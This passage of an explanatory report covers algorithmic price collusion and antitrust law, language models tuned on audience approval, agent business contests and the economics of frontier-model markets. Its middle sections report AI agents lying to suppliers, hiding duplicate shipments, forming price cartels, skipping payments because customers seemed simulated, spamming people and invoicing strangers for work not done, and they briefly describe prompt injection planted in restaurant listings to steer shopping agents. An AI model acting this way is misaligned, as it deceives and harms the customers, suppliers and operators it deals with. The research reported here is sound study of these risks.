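The programs sometimes kept profits high through retaliation. When few random trades disturbed the price and many investors traded without regard to information, an unusual price movement was a sign that someone had traded too heavily, and the other programs responded by trading heavily themselves. Under other conditions, the programs traded less heavily because of a bias in learning. A program that lost money on a large trade through bad luck would then avoid large trades, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. If all the programs avoid large trades for this reason, they all profit. This complicates the view that only retaliation can keep profits high for long.

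Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. Brown points out that the researchers themselves rule out agreement, communication and intent, and asks how a secret agreement can exist without an agreement. The objection is more to the word than to the finding, since other investors lose the same money either way, but competition law depends on whether conduct counts as collusion.

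### The gap in the law and the RealPage case

Competition law mostly forbids agreements, so two shop owners break the law if they meet and agree to charge $1.92, but usually not if they reach that price by watching each other. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for communication because high prices alone rarely prove collusion, and because nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. So in most countries, a firm that independently adopts a learning program does nothing illegal, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise.

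The best-known American case about pricing software avoids this problem because it involved shared data. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it helped landlords fix prices. Landlords supplied confidential information about their own rents, and the software used it to advise their competitors. The government also claimed that RealPage pushed landlords to accept its recommendations automatically. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) reports that a RealPage executive, when asked about the software's role in a 14.5 percent rent increase in Nashville, replied, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

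RealPage denied breaking the law and settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying a penalty. *DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Lawsuit With RealPage* (Williams, 2025) reports that the company must stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents. It must also retrain its existing models and stop training models on data from active leases. RealPage said it had already made or planned these changes. The Justice Department defended the deal against a group that wanted tougher enforcement, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. The state's own case was still active then, as WSOC-TV reported in *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

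In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, who also deny wrongdoing. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that payments are calculated from estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. Because all these defendants settled, no court has decided whether their use of the software amounted to price-fixing. The renters' claims against RealPage continue.

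The federal settlement would not affect two landlords who each trained a program on publicly advertised rents. California's law AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, goes somewhat further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The data can be public or confidential, as A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) explains. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to follow the algorithm's recommendations. It does not define coercion, and National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a September 2026 survey, says courts will have to settle the meaning.

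AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. Plaintiffs have to show that an agreement is plausible, but no longer have to rule out that the sellers acted independently. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*. New York's law is narrower and bans landlords from using certain rent-setting software. Connecticut has since enacted a similar restriction.

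California's law still leaves most of the gap open, because shops that develop separate learning programs do not share a common algorithm. Two shops that both use GPT-5.2 might share one, but someone would also have to prove an agreement or coercion.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could instead obtain a company's program and test it in a simulated version of its market. Clark and Ershov propose that authorities flag a program that retaliates against price cuts. Such testing is practical for a Q-learning program, whose table contains its response to every situation. It is harder for a language model, since changing a few words in the instructions can change its prices. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, but such assurances are unreliable.

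## Language models competing for customers and audiences

A language model that writes advertisements, emails suppliers or drafts a politician's posts can win customers or supporters by misleading them, whereas a pricing program can only change a price. Researchers have tested two ways that competition could push a model towards this. A company could train the model by keeping whichever version sells best, or the owner could instruct it to make as much money as possible.

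### Training on an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products from their Amazon descriptions, campaign statements from real candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles.

They used two small models that anyone can download and alter, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, reasoning privately before each one. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with different personalities. Each member wrote some thoughts about the two messages and chose one.

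El and Zou turned these choices into training in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the message that most of the audience chose, together with the reasoning behind it, and discards the other. It then trains the model to make the kept text more likely, by minimising the average of:

L = −log π(m | a)

Here a is the product description (or biography, or article), m is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability the model assigns to writing m when given a. The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought:

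L = −log π(m | a) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here tᵢ stands for member i's thoughts, and the sum covers all 20 members. A vote only shows which pitch won, while the thoughts may also show what customers liked, such as the mention of a soft material.

El and Zou then compared the trained models with the untrained ones on 1,024 new items in each setting. GPT-4o checked every message against its source. With text feedback, the results were:

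| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts also became more common. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm type. The exception was Llama, which made fewer false claims on social media after training.

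The paper's abstract makes some of these effects sound larger than they are. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the first figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. The 14 percent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of Llama's pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou got similar answers when they ran GPT-4o's check three times, but that doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same small rise. The result for Qwen on social media is much harder to dismiss, since false posts rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49.

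Real people responded much as the simulated customers did. People shown pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama, preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. This supports using the simulation to measure persuasion in sales. El and Zou did not run the same check for votes or social media engagement.

### Why approval can favour false claims

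The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so they could not tell whether a feature was invented. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's pitches contain an invented feature, and that such a pitch beats one without an invented feature 60 percent of the time. In about 3.9 percent of pairs, exactly one pitch contains an invented feature, and that pitch wins in 60 percent of these, or 2.35 percent of all pairs. In another 0.04 percent, both pitches contain one. So about 2.4 percent of winning pitches contain an invented feature, compared with 2 percent of all pitches.

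If the model learned to reproduce that share exactly, and the company repeated the process ten times, the share would pass 11 percent. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting false advertising or even knowing about it. But if invented details lost more often than they won, training would remove them, which may be what happened with Llama on social media.

El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful, but false claims still rose. The instruction could not prevent this because it applied to both messages in a pair, and only the audience chose between them. When a misleading pitch beat an honest one, the model was trained on the misleading pitch as an example of how to respond to an instruction to be truthful.

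Some of the increase in false claims may come from training a model on its own pitches, regardless of which ones the audience prefers. In sales, Qwen won hardly any more customers after training, yet its false claims rose from 0.9 to 1.3 percent, or to 1.4 percent with rejection fine-tuning. Comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the effect comes from the audience.

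A monopolist that tuned its advertising this way would put the same pressure on its model. Competition makes it harder to stop, because a seller that refuses to train its model would win about 44 customers in 100 against a rival using the trained Llama. If both sellers trained their models, each would return to half the market, and customers would read more false claims from both.

In a real shop, though, the customer receives the product and can return it. A seller that wins 56 customers instead of 50 by inventing a feature ends up with fewer sales if seven of them return the product, and some of the others may leave bad reviews. Deceptive selling is also illegal in the United States under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which El and Zou used as the basis for their test for misleading pitches. These checks are weaker in politics and on social media, where there is no purchase to refund.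 The experiment also found its largest increase in false claims on social media.

### Rival vending machines

El and Zou's models are far smaller than the best current ones, and nobody had tuned those models to run a business. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, studies what the best models do when they are simply told to make money. In the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day, and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

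In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each has its own score. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) covers four games among three new models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol won three and finished with an average of $10,530. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 and xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930. All three made more in separate games without competitors, where GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428.

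Models sometimes misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. By this standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told another it was paying $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused. The second supplier agreed to $1.00. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals, refused most refunds, and wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

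None of the three engaged in price fixing, and Opus 5.5 considered and rejected the idea about thirty times. Earlier models had behaved very differently. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also sent rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often and that the company found no deception. Opus 5 then proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. In one contest that summer, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

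The aim of the contest was the same throughout, so these swings suggest that a model's conduct depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Competition does not force every model to cheat, and the best scores do not require cheating. GPT-6 Astra, which earned the most without competitors ($15,515), never lied. Still, Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, and the fake soda price worked. A developer that picked the most profitable version of its model could therefore choose a less honest one, even though the best model on the market is honest.

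It is also unclear how much the rivalry itself contributes to misconduct. Opus 5.5 invented the soda price in a game without competitors, where the instruction to maximise its balance was apparently enough to prompt this. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an August summary of the tests, describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena. But the Arena also gives each model rivals to deceive and conspire with, so some of the difference may come from more opportunities for misconduct.

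Models may also behave worse because they detect that the business isn't real. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson showed Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". That model might treat real customers better if it could tell them from simulated ones. The contest also has a fixed end date, after which a lie cannot lose the business any customers, whereas a real company normally expects to need its suppliers next year.

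### When the buyer is also a program

Shoppers can use language models as well, and sellers then have to persuade a program. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with models on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, from 300 restaurants. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants, questioned their agents, chose an offer and paid. The customer's gain was:

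U = V × F − P

P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a suitable meal, which the researchers set at twice the average price. If the dishes cost $15 on average, a suitable meal is worth $30, and a customer who pays $12 for it gains $18. A customer who pays $12 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating loses $12.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible total gain when the agents received a list of the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants, regardless of how many they saw.

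Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Bansal and colleagues found that a quick reply was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as a better offer. Restaurants in such a market would gain more from faster replies than from better food or lower prices. Stock exchanges create the same misdirected race by handling orders one at a time. The remedy is similar to a batch auction but easier to introduce, because a shopper's agent could wait for several offers and then compare them.

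The researchers also tested whether dishonest sellers could manipulate these agents. They gave restaurants fake awards, fake reviews and scare stories about competitors. In other tests, they used prompt injection, placing text disguised as official instructions to the customer's agent in the restaurant's description. They found weaknesses across the models they tested, but those models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

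Shopping agents that accept such claims would reward dishonest sellers, just as El and Zou's simulated customers did. But an agent can check far more than a person would bother to, for instance by questioning dozens of restaurants or looking up each award. Shopping agents could therefore make deception more or less profitable, depending on whether they do this checking.

### Agents with real money

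Some companies have given models real money and real customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. None of the seven businesses earned anything. Within 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 had sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and spammed them until one recipient complained publicly.

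The dishonesty was not profitable here, and email providers and recipients reacted within days. It reached real people, so misconduct is not limited to simulations, though a model may have believed it was in one. The seven models also had no particular customers to take from each other, so, as with the soda price, the goal of making money was enough to prompt misconduct without a rival.

Andon Labs ran a stricter contest in late November and early December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent the least. Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost about $203 on average, according to Andon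 Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. The contest lasted about three days, which is too short for reputation to affect sales, so it provides little evidence about whether honesty is profitable in the long run.

Human customers can also exploit the agents. When a Claude-based agent ran a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office, staff talked it into steep discounts, and it lost money at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs has since put another such agent, Luna, in charge of a San Francisco shop with two human employees and a $100,000 budget.

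In all these trials, the agents sold to people. There is still little field evidence on agents trading with each other, although the means to do so already exist. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment system for agents that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

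## The market for frontier models since GPT-4

Most of the agents in these contests ran on models from a few developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, the economists Korinek and Vipra have studied whether the market for such models will shrink to one or two sellers. They rewrote their paper several times as the market changed, so readers can compare their forecasts with what happened.

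### Why the market might support only a few firms

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale. The developer pays for pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from huge amounts of text, and then spends a smaller sum adapting the model to particular uses. After that, another copy costs almost nothing, and the developer pays only for the computing time each answer takes.

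Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each use costs 2 cents. A developer whose model is used 1 billion times spends an average of $1.02 per use, including $1 for training. A developer whose model is used 10 billion times spends only 12 cents per use, including 10 cents for training. If the larger developer charged 12 cents, the smaller one would lose 90 cents per use by matching that price.

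Korinek and Vipra add that one model can write code, plan a holiday and edit a report, so its developer can spread the training cost over many industries. Economists call this an economy of scope, and it is unavailable to a specialist, which has to recover its costs from one industry.

Talent and data are also scarce. Researchers like to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them. Many websites now block the crawlers that collect training text. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, which suggests that newcomers will have less free text to collect than the first developers did.

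Korinek and Vipra draw two concerns from this. The first is that the market could tip, as the markets for many online platforms did. Those markets attracted many companies that lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors could charge monopoly prices. Korinek and Vipra don't think the comparison is exact, because network effects are much weaker for models. A ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Data from users does help improve models, but it isn't the main source of improvement. The stronger reasons to expect tipping are economies of scale and scope, users' reluctance to switch, and the possibility that a lab with the best model will use it to build the next one faster.

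The other concern is vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production. A company that sells chips or cloud services, or owns a popular office suite, could favour its own model and disadvantage rival developers. Integration can also help customers, because a company that supplies its own chips doesn't pay another firm's markup on them.

### Price wars and quality races

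Two developers with equally good models may recover none of their training costs. Suppose they have the costs above and split 10 billion uses evenly. Each breaks even at 22 cents a use, since training costs it 20 cents for each of its 5 billion uses. But a developer that cuts its price to 21 cents could win all 10 billion uses and make $900 million. Its rival cannot get back the $1 billion it has already spent, so selling at any price above 2 cents is better for it than selling nothing. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls to 2 cents and each loses the full cost of training.

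Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to it in 2024, when many observers believed that prices barely covered running costs. Prices stay higher if the models differ, if customers are slow to switch, or if neither developer has enough chips to serve everyone.

The obvious way out of a price war is to build a better model, but this can also keep the number of firms small. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. In some industries technology determines this cost, as when a firm must build a factory of some minimum size to be efficient. In others firms choose how much to sink, because they can always spend more on research or advertising to make their product more attractive. Sutton called costs of this second kind endogenous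 sunk costs.

In a simple model, customers spend a total of S, and N equally good firms each earn S/N² before paying their fixed cost. If technology sets the fixed cost at $1 billion, firms enter until S/N² falls to $1 billion. A market of $16 billion then has room for 4 firms, and a market of $1,600 billion has room for 40.

Now let each firm choose its quality, and let γ be the percentage by which the fixed cost rises when a firm makes its product 1 percent better. Firms again enter until profits disappear, but the number of firms now satisfies:

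(N − 1)² / N = γ / 2

If γ is 4.5, N is 4, regardless of market size, which does not appear in the equation. The four firms each spend $1 billion in a $16 billion market and $100 billion in a $1,600 billion market. A larger market makes a quality advantage more valuable, so every firm spends more to gain one, and that spending uses up the revenue that would have supported new entrants.

Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether training costs or the market would grow faster. In Sutton's model the two grow together, because developers spend more when the market is larger. Cheaper technology doesn't make room for more firms either. If a discovery halves the cost of reaching every level of quality, the four firms spend as much as before and build better models.

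The result depends on customers being willing to pay for quality. If many of them only want a model that is good enough, firms with cheap models can survive without joining the race.

### From one leader to sixteen developers

In their first draft, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market with one leader, OpenAI. GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI that year, including 30 percent through Microsoft's products, while Google's share was 7 percent.

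By the spring there were two leading models, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reported that the two scored about the same on a test of general knowledge, clearly ahead of the next model. Korinek and Vipra expected concentration at the frontier and intense competition behind it. They also expected new models from Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI, but were unsure whether any would catch up.

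Other developers closed the gap with GPT-4 within months. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies in September 2024 whose models had passed the original GPT-4, and by November the count was 16. xAI ranked third on a popular leaderboard 17 months after its founding. Anthropic's best model had ranked sixth of the seven in the spring comparison, but a newer one briefly led the leaderboard in March.

The leaderboard, LMSYS, asks people to choose the better of two models' answers and turns their choices into scores. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, it should win with probability:

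P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1,340 and Google's scored 1,303, which means OpenAI's would beat Google's only 55 percent of the time. It would beat the fourth-placed model, from Anthropic, 58 percent of the time. These models were close substitutes, and the forecast that only one or two firms would be at the frontier was wrong, at least for that year.

But the count of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks. By then the original GPT-4 scored 1,186, low enough that OpenAI's newest model would have beaten it about 71 percent of the time. A company that passed GPT-4 in late 2024 was passing a level the leader had reached 20 months earlier. Many companies could do that, which fits the part of the forecast about competition behind the frontier.

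Some developers were already leaving the market. Inflection had the fourth-best model in the spring comparison, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the three startups had realised that rising training costs would leave room for fewer firms. They used xAI as an example of how open the market was to a newcomer with enough money. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company.

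Korinek and Vipra kept their forecast despite the 2024 results. In the version of their paper published in 2025, they warn that the market could still concentrate and even produce natural monopolies, where one firm can serve all customers more cheaply than two could.

### DeepSeek and the followers

DeepSeek seemed to show in January 2025 that a newcomer could reach the frontier cheaply. Its reasoning model R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's far more expensive o1 on many tests, and it was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek estimated in its technical report on V3, the model R1 was built on, that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

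The $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, as DeepSeek stated in the same report. It also excluded whatever DeepSeek gained from following other developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. A follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), copy techniques the leader has shown to work, or buy similar training data for less.

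This is a serious obstacle to lock-in, because a leader that spends heavily to be first also makes the next model cheaper for everyone behind it. But followers who depend on the leader can stay close without ever overtaking it. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, despite constant talk of China catching up. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so they probably lag by a similar amount, although the ChinaTalk estimate covers Chinese models in general.

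### Cheap models and expensive ones

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a standard test. The cheapest cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's price per token fell by 92 percent in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, while its models became better and faster.

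A developer therefore cannot earn much for long from a model that others have matched. Meta gave its Llama models away in this period. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta entered the market late, earned most of its income from advertising, and could only become a significant competitor by offering a free model. They write that competition had "pushed the price of the model all the way to zero".

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, and its low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. The index covers many kinds of work, and a model that scores 36 may be good enough for sorting emails. If most customers found such a model good enough for most tasks, though, the expensive models would have few buyers.

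Anthropic's revenue, however, suggests that companies pay large amounts for quality even though cheap models are widely available, as Sutton's argument requires. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, about 1 percent of a market that analysts put at $3 billion. It rose to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

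### A change of leader in a concentrated market

Shares of business spending show the change most clearly. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated what companies spent on access to language models:

| Developer | Share in 2023 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Menlo Ventures has an interest in these market share figures because it has invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic's later accounts make rapid growth easy to believe. The developer that led in 2023 lost almost half its share in two years, yet the market was still concentrated. The three largest developers had 88 percent of it, and their shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

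Anthropic's position is not secure either. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to model quality, saying that customers disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, many business customers switch when a rival's model improves. Users of chat assistants may switch less readily because they build up habits and stored conversations.

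Developers themselves measure their leads in months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark in a sceptical account of Anthropic's pauses. Amodei had a reason to make the loss sound large.

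Public rankings may misrepresent these leads. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. The developers can use these models but customers can't switch to them, so a gap in capability could grow without appearing in prices or market shares.

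### How much a training run costs now

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. These figures challenge the idea that ever larger training runs keep newcomers out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not just more compute, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

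If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what a developer can get from an Nvidia H100, then 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost roughly $140 million.

Korinek and Vipra's sources had implied a much larger figure. Spending on compute for frontier training runs had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. At that growth rate, a frontier run would cost about $3.8 billion in 2026. The starting point was uncertain, because an earlier Epoch estimate implied that the compute for Gemini cost more than $400 million.

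*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the small number includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the number applies to "most" models, so the largest ones may have used more. Those may be the models a newcomer would have to beat.

The final training run is also only a small part of a developer's spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. A $140 million run would be less than 2 percent of that. Much of the rest goes on experiments, which developers need to discover the algorithms that make the final run cheap.

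Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With this formula, a newcomer that hired equally good researchers but had a tenth of the compute for experiments would progress at 35 percent of the leader's pace. The exponents are assumptions, but having less compute would very likely slow the newcomer, because researchers need to test their ideas to learn which ones work.

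Whether algorithmic progress helps newcomers depends on who knows about it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. A newcomer in 2025 could have used all of these improvements for free. The proportions may differ at the frontier, where training takes around 10²⁶ operations, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁹.

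Private improvements do not spread so easily. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it cannot see their figures. A company without Anthropic's methods might need several times the compute to train the same model. McCandlish also said that disclosing Anthropic's own figures would hurt it competitively, which suggests that rivals could learn from the figures alone.

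Kaplan's figures therefore make it more plausible that several well-funded developers can stay near the frontier, because none of them needs a multibillion-dollar training run for every model. They are much weaker evidence that a start-up with $140 million could do the same. In Sutton's model, when quality becomes cheaper, existing firms build better products rather than spend less, and Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled in the year when most of its training runs stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

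### Fierce competition or a delayed shake-out

In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and cited the almost weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Asked whether four or five large labs were enough, he gave no number but said the falling cost of building a competitive model was a good sign. He worried most that monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers.

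A less optimistic reading is that investors are paying for this competition and that it will end when they stop, which would repeat the history of online platforms that Korinek and Vipra describe. Investors have certainly supplied a great deal of money. Thezvi's *AI #162* notes that OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring of 2026. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

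Anthropic's accounts, published in October before that sale, are the best evidence so far on whether a developer can cover its own costs. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for half a year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the value of what it owed them rose with the company's value. The charge involved no cash leaving the company, so most of the loss does not support the pessimistic view.

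Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million over the six months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Investors paid for the earlier years, when Anthropic lost a total of $11.6 billion on operations while earning $5 billion in revenue.

The accounts also suggest that prices at the frontier are no longer close to running costs. Anthropic spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Even if none of that had gone to training, customers would have paid almost twice what it cost to run the models. Other costs of serving customers, such as payments to companies that resell Claude, would reduce the margin. Still, this doesn't look like the price war of 2024, and it means Anthropic has some market power despite strong rivals.

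One company's profit does not show that the others are profitable. OpenAI has postponed its share sale until 2027 and has not had to publish comparable accounts. Anthropic's future costs are also much larger than its past ones. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, describes the business as thriving apart from a "$441 billion asterisk" for its spending commitments, and thezvi puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's pace of $67 billion a year, those sums equal six and a half to twelve years of revenue. The company can afford them only if it keeps growing quickly.

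Investors had become less patient by the autumn. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in technology shares as investors doubted that data centres and chips would pay for themselves soon enough. If money became scarce, developers without large profits from another business would probably be the first to have to merge or drop out. Google could keep funding its models from its advertising income.

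Ferguson and the pessimists could both be right. A few firms that release better models every week are competing hard, and in Sutton's account this kind of competition leaves no room for a tenth or twentieth firm. The market since GPT-4 looks more like this than like the monopoly that seemed possible in 2023. It is concentrated, but its leader has changed, and the price of a model falls sharply soon after other firms can match it.

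## Chips, cloud computing and cross-ownership

Developers compete hard to sell models, but they all need computing power, which far fewer companies supply. If those suppliers have market power, they can take most of the profit from AI even while model prices keep falling. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to the leading developers, resell those developers' models to businesses, and build rival models. They also own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

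### From chip-making machines to electricity

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits on chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia designs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory that these chips need.

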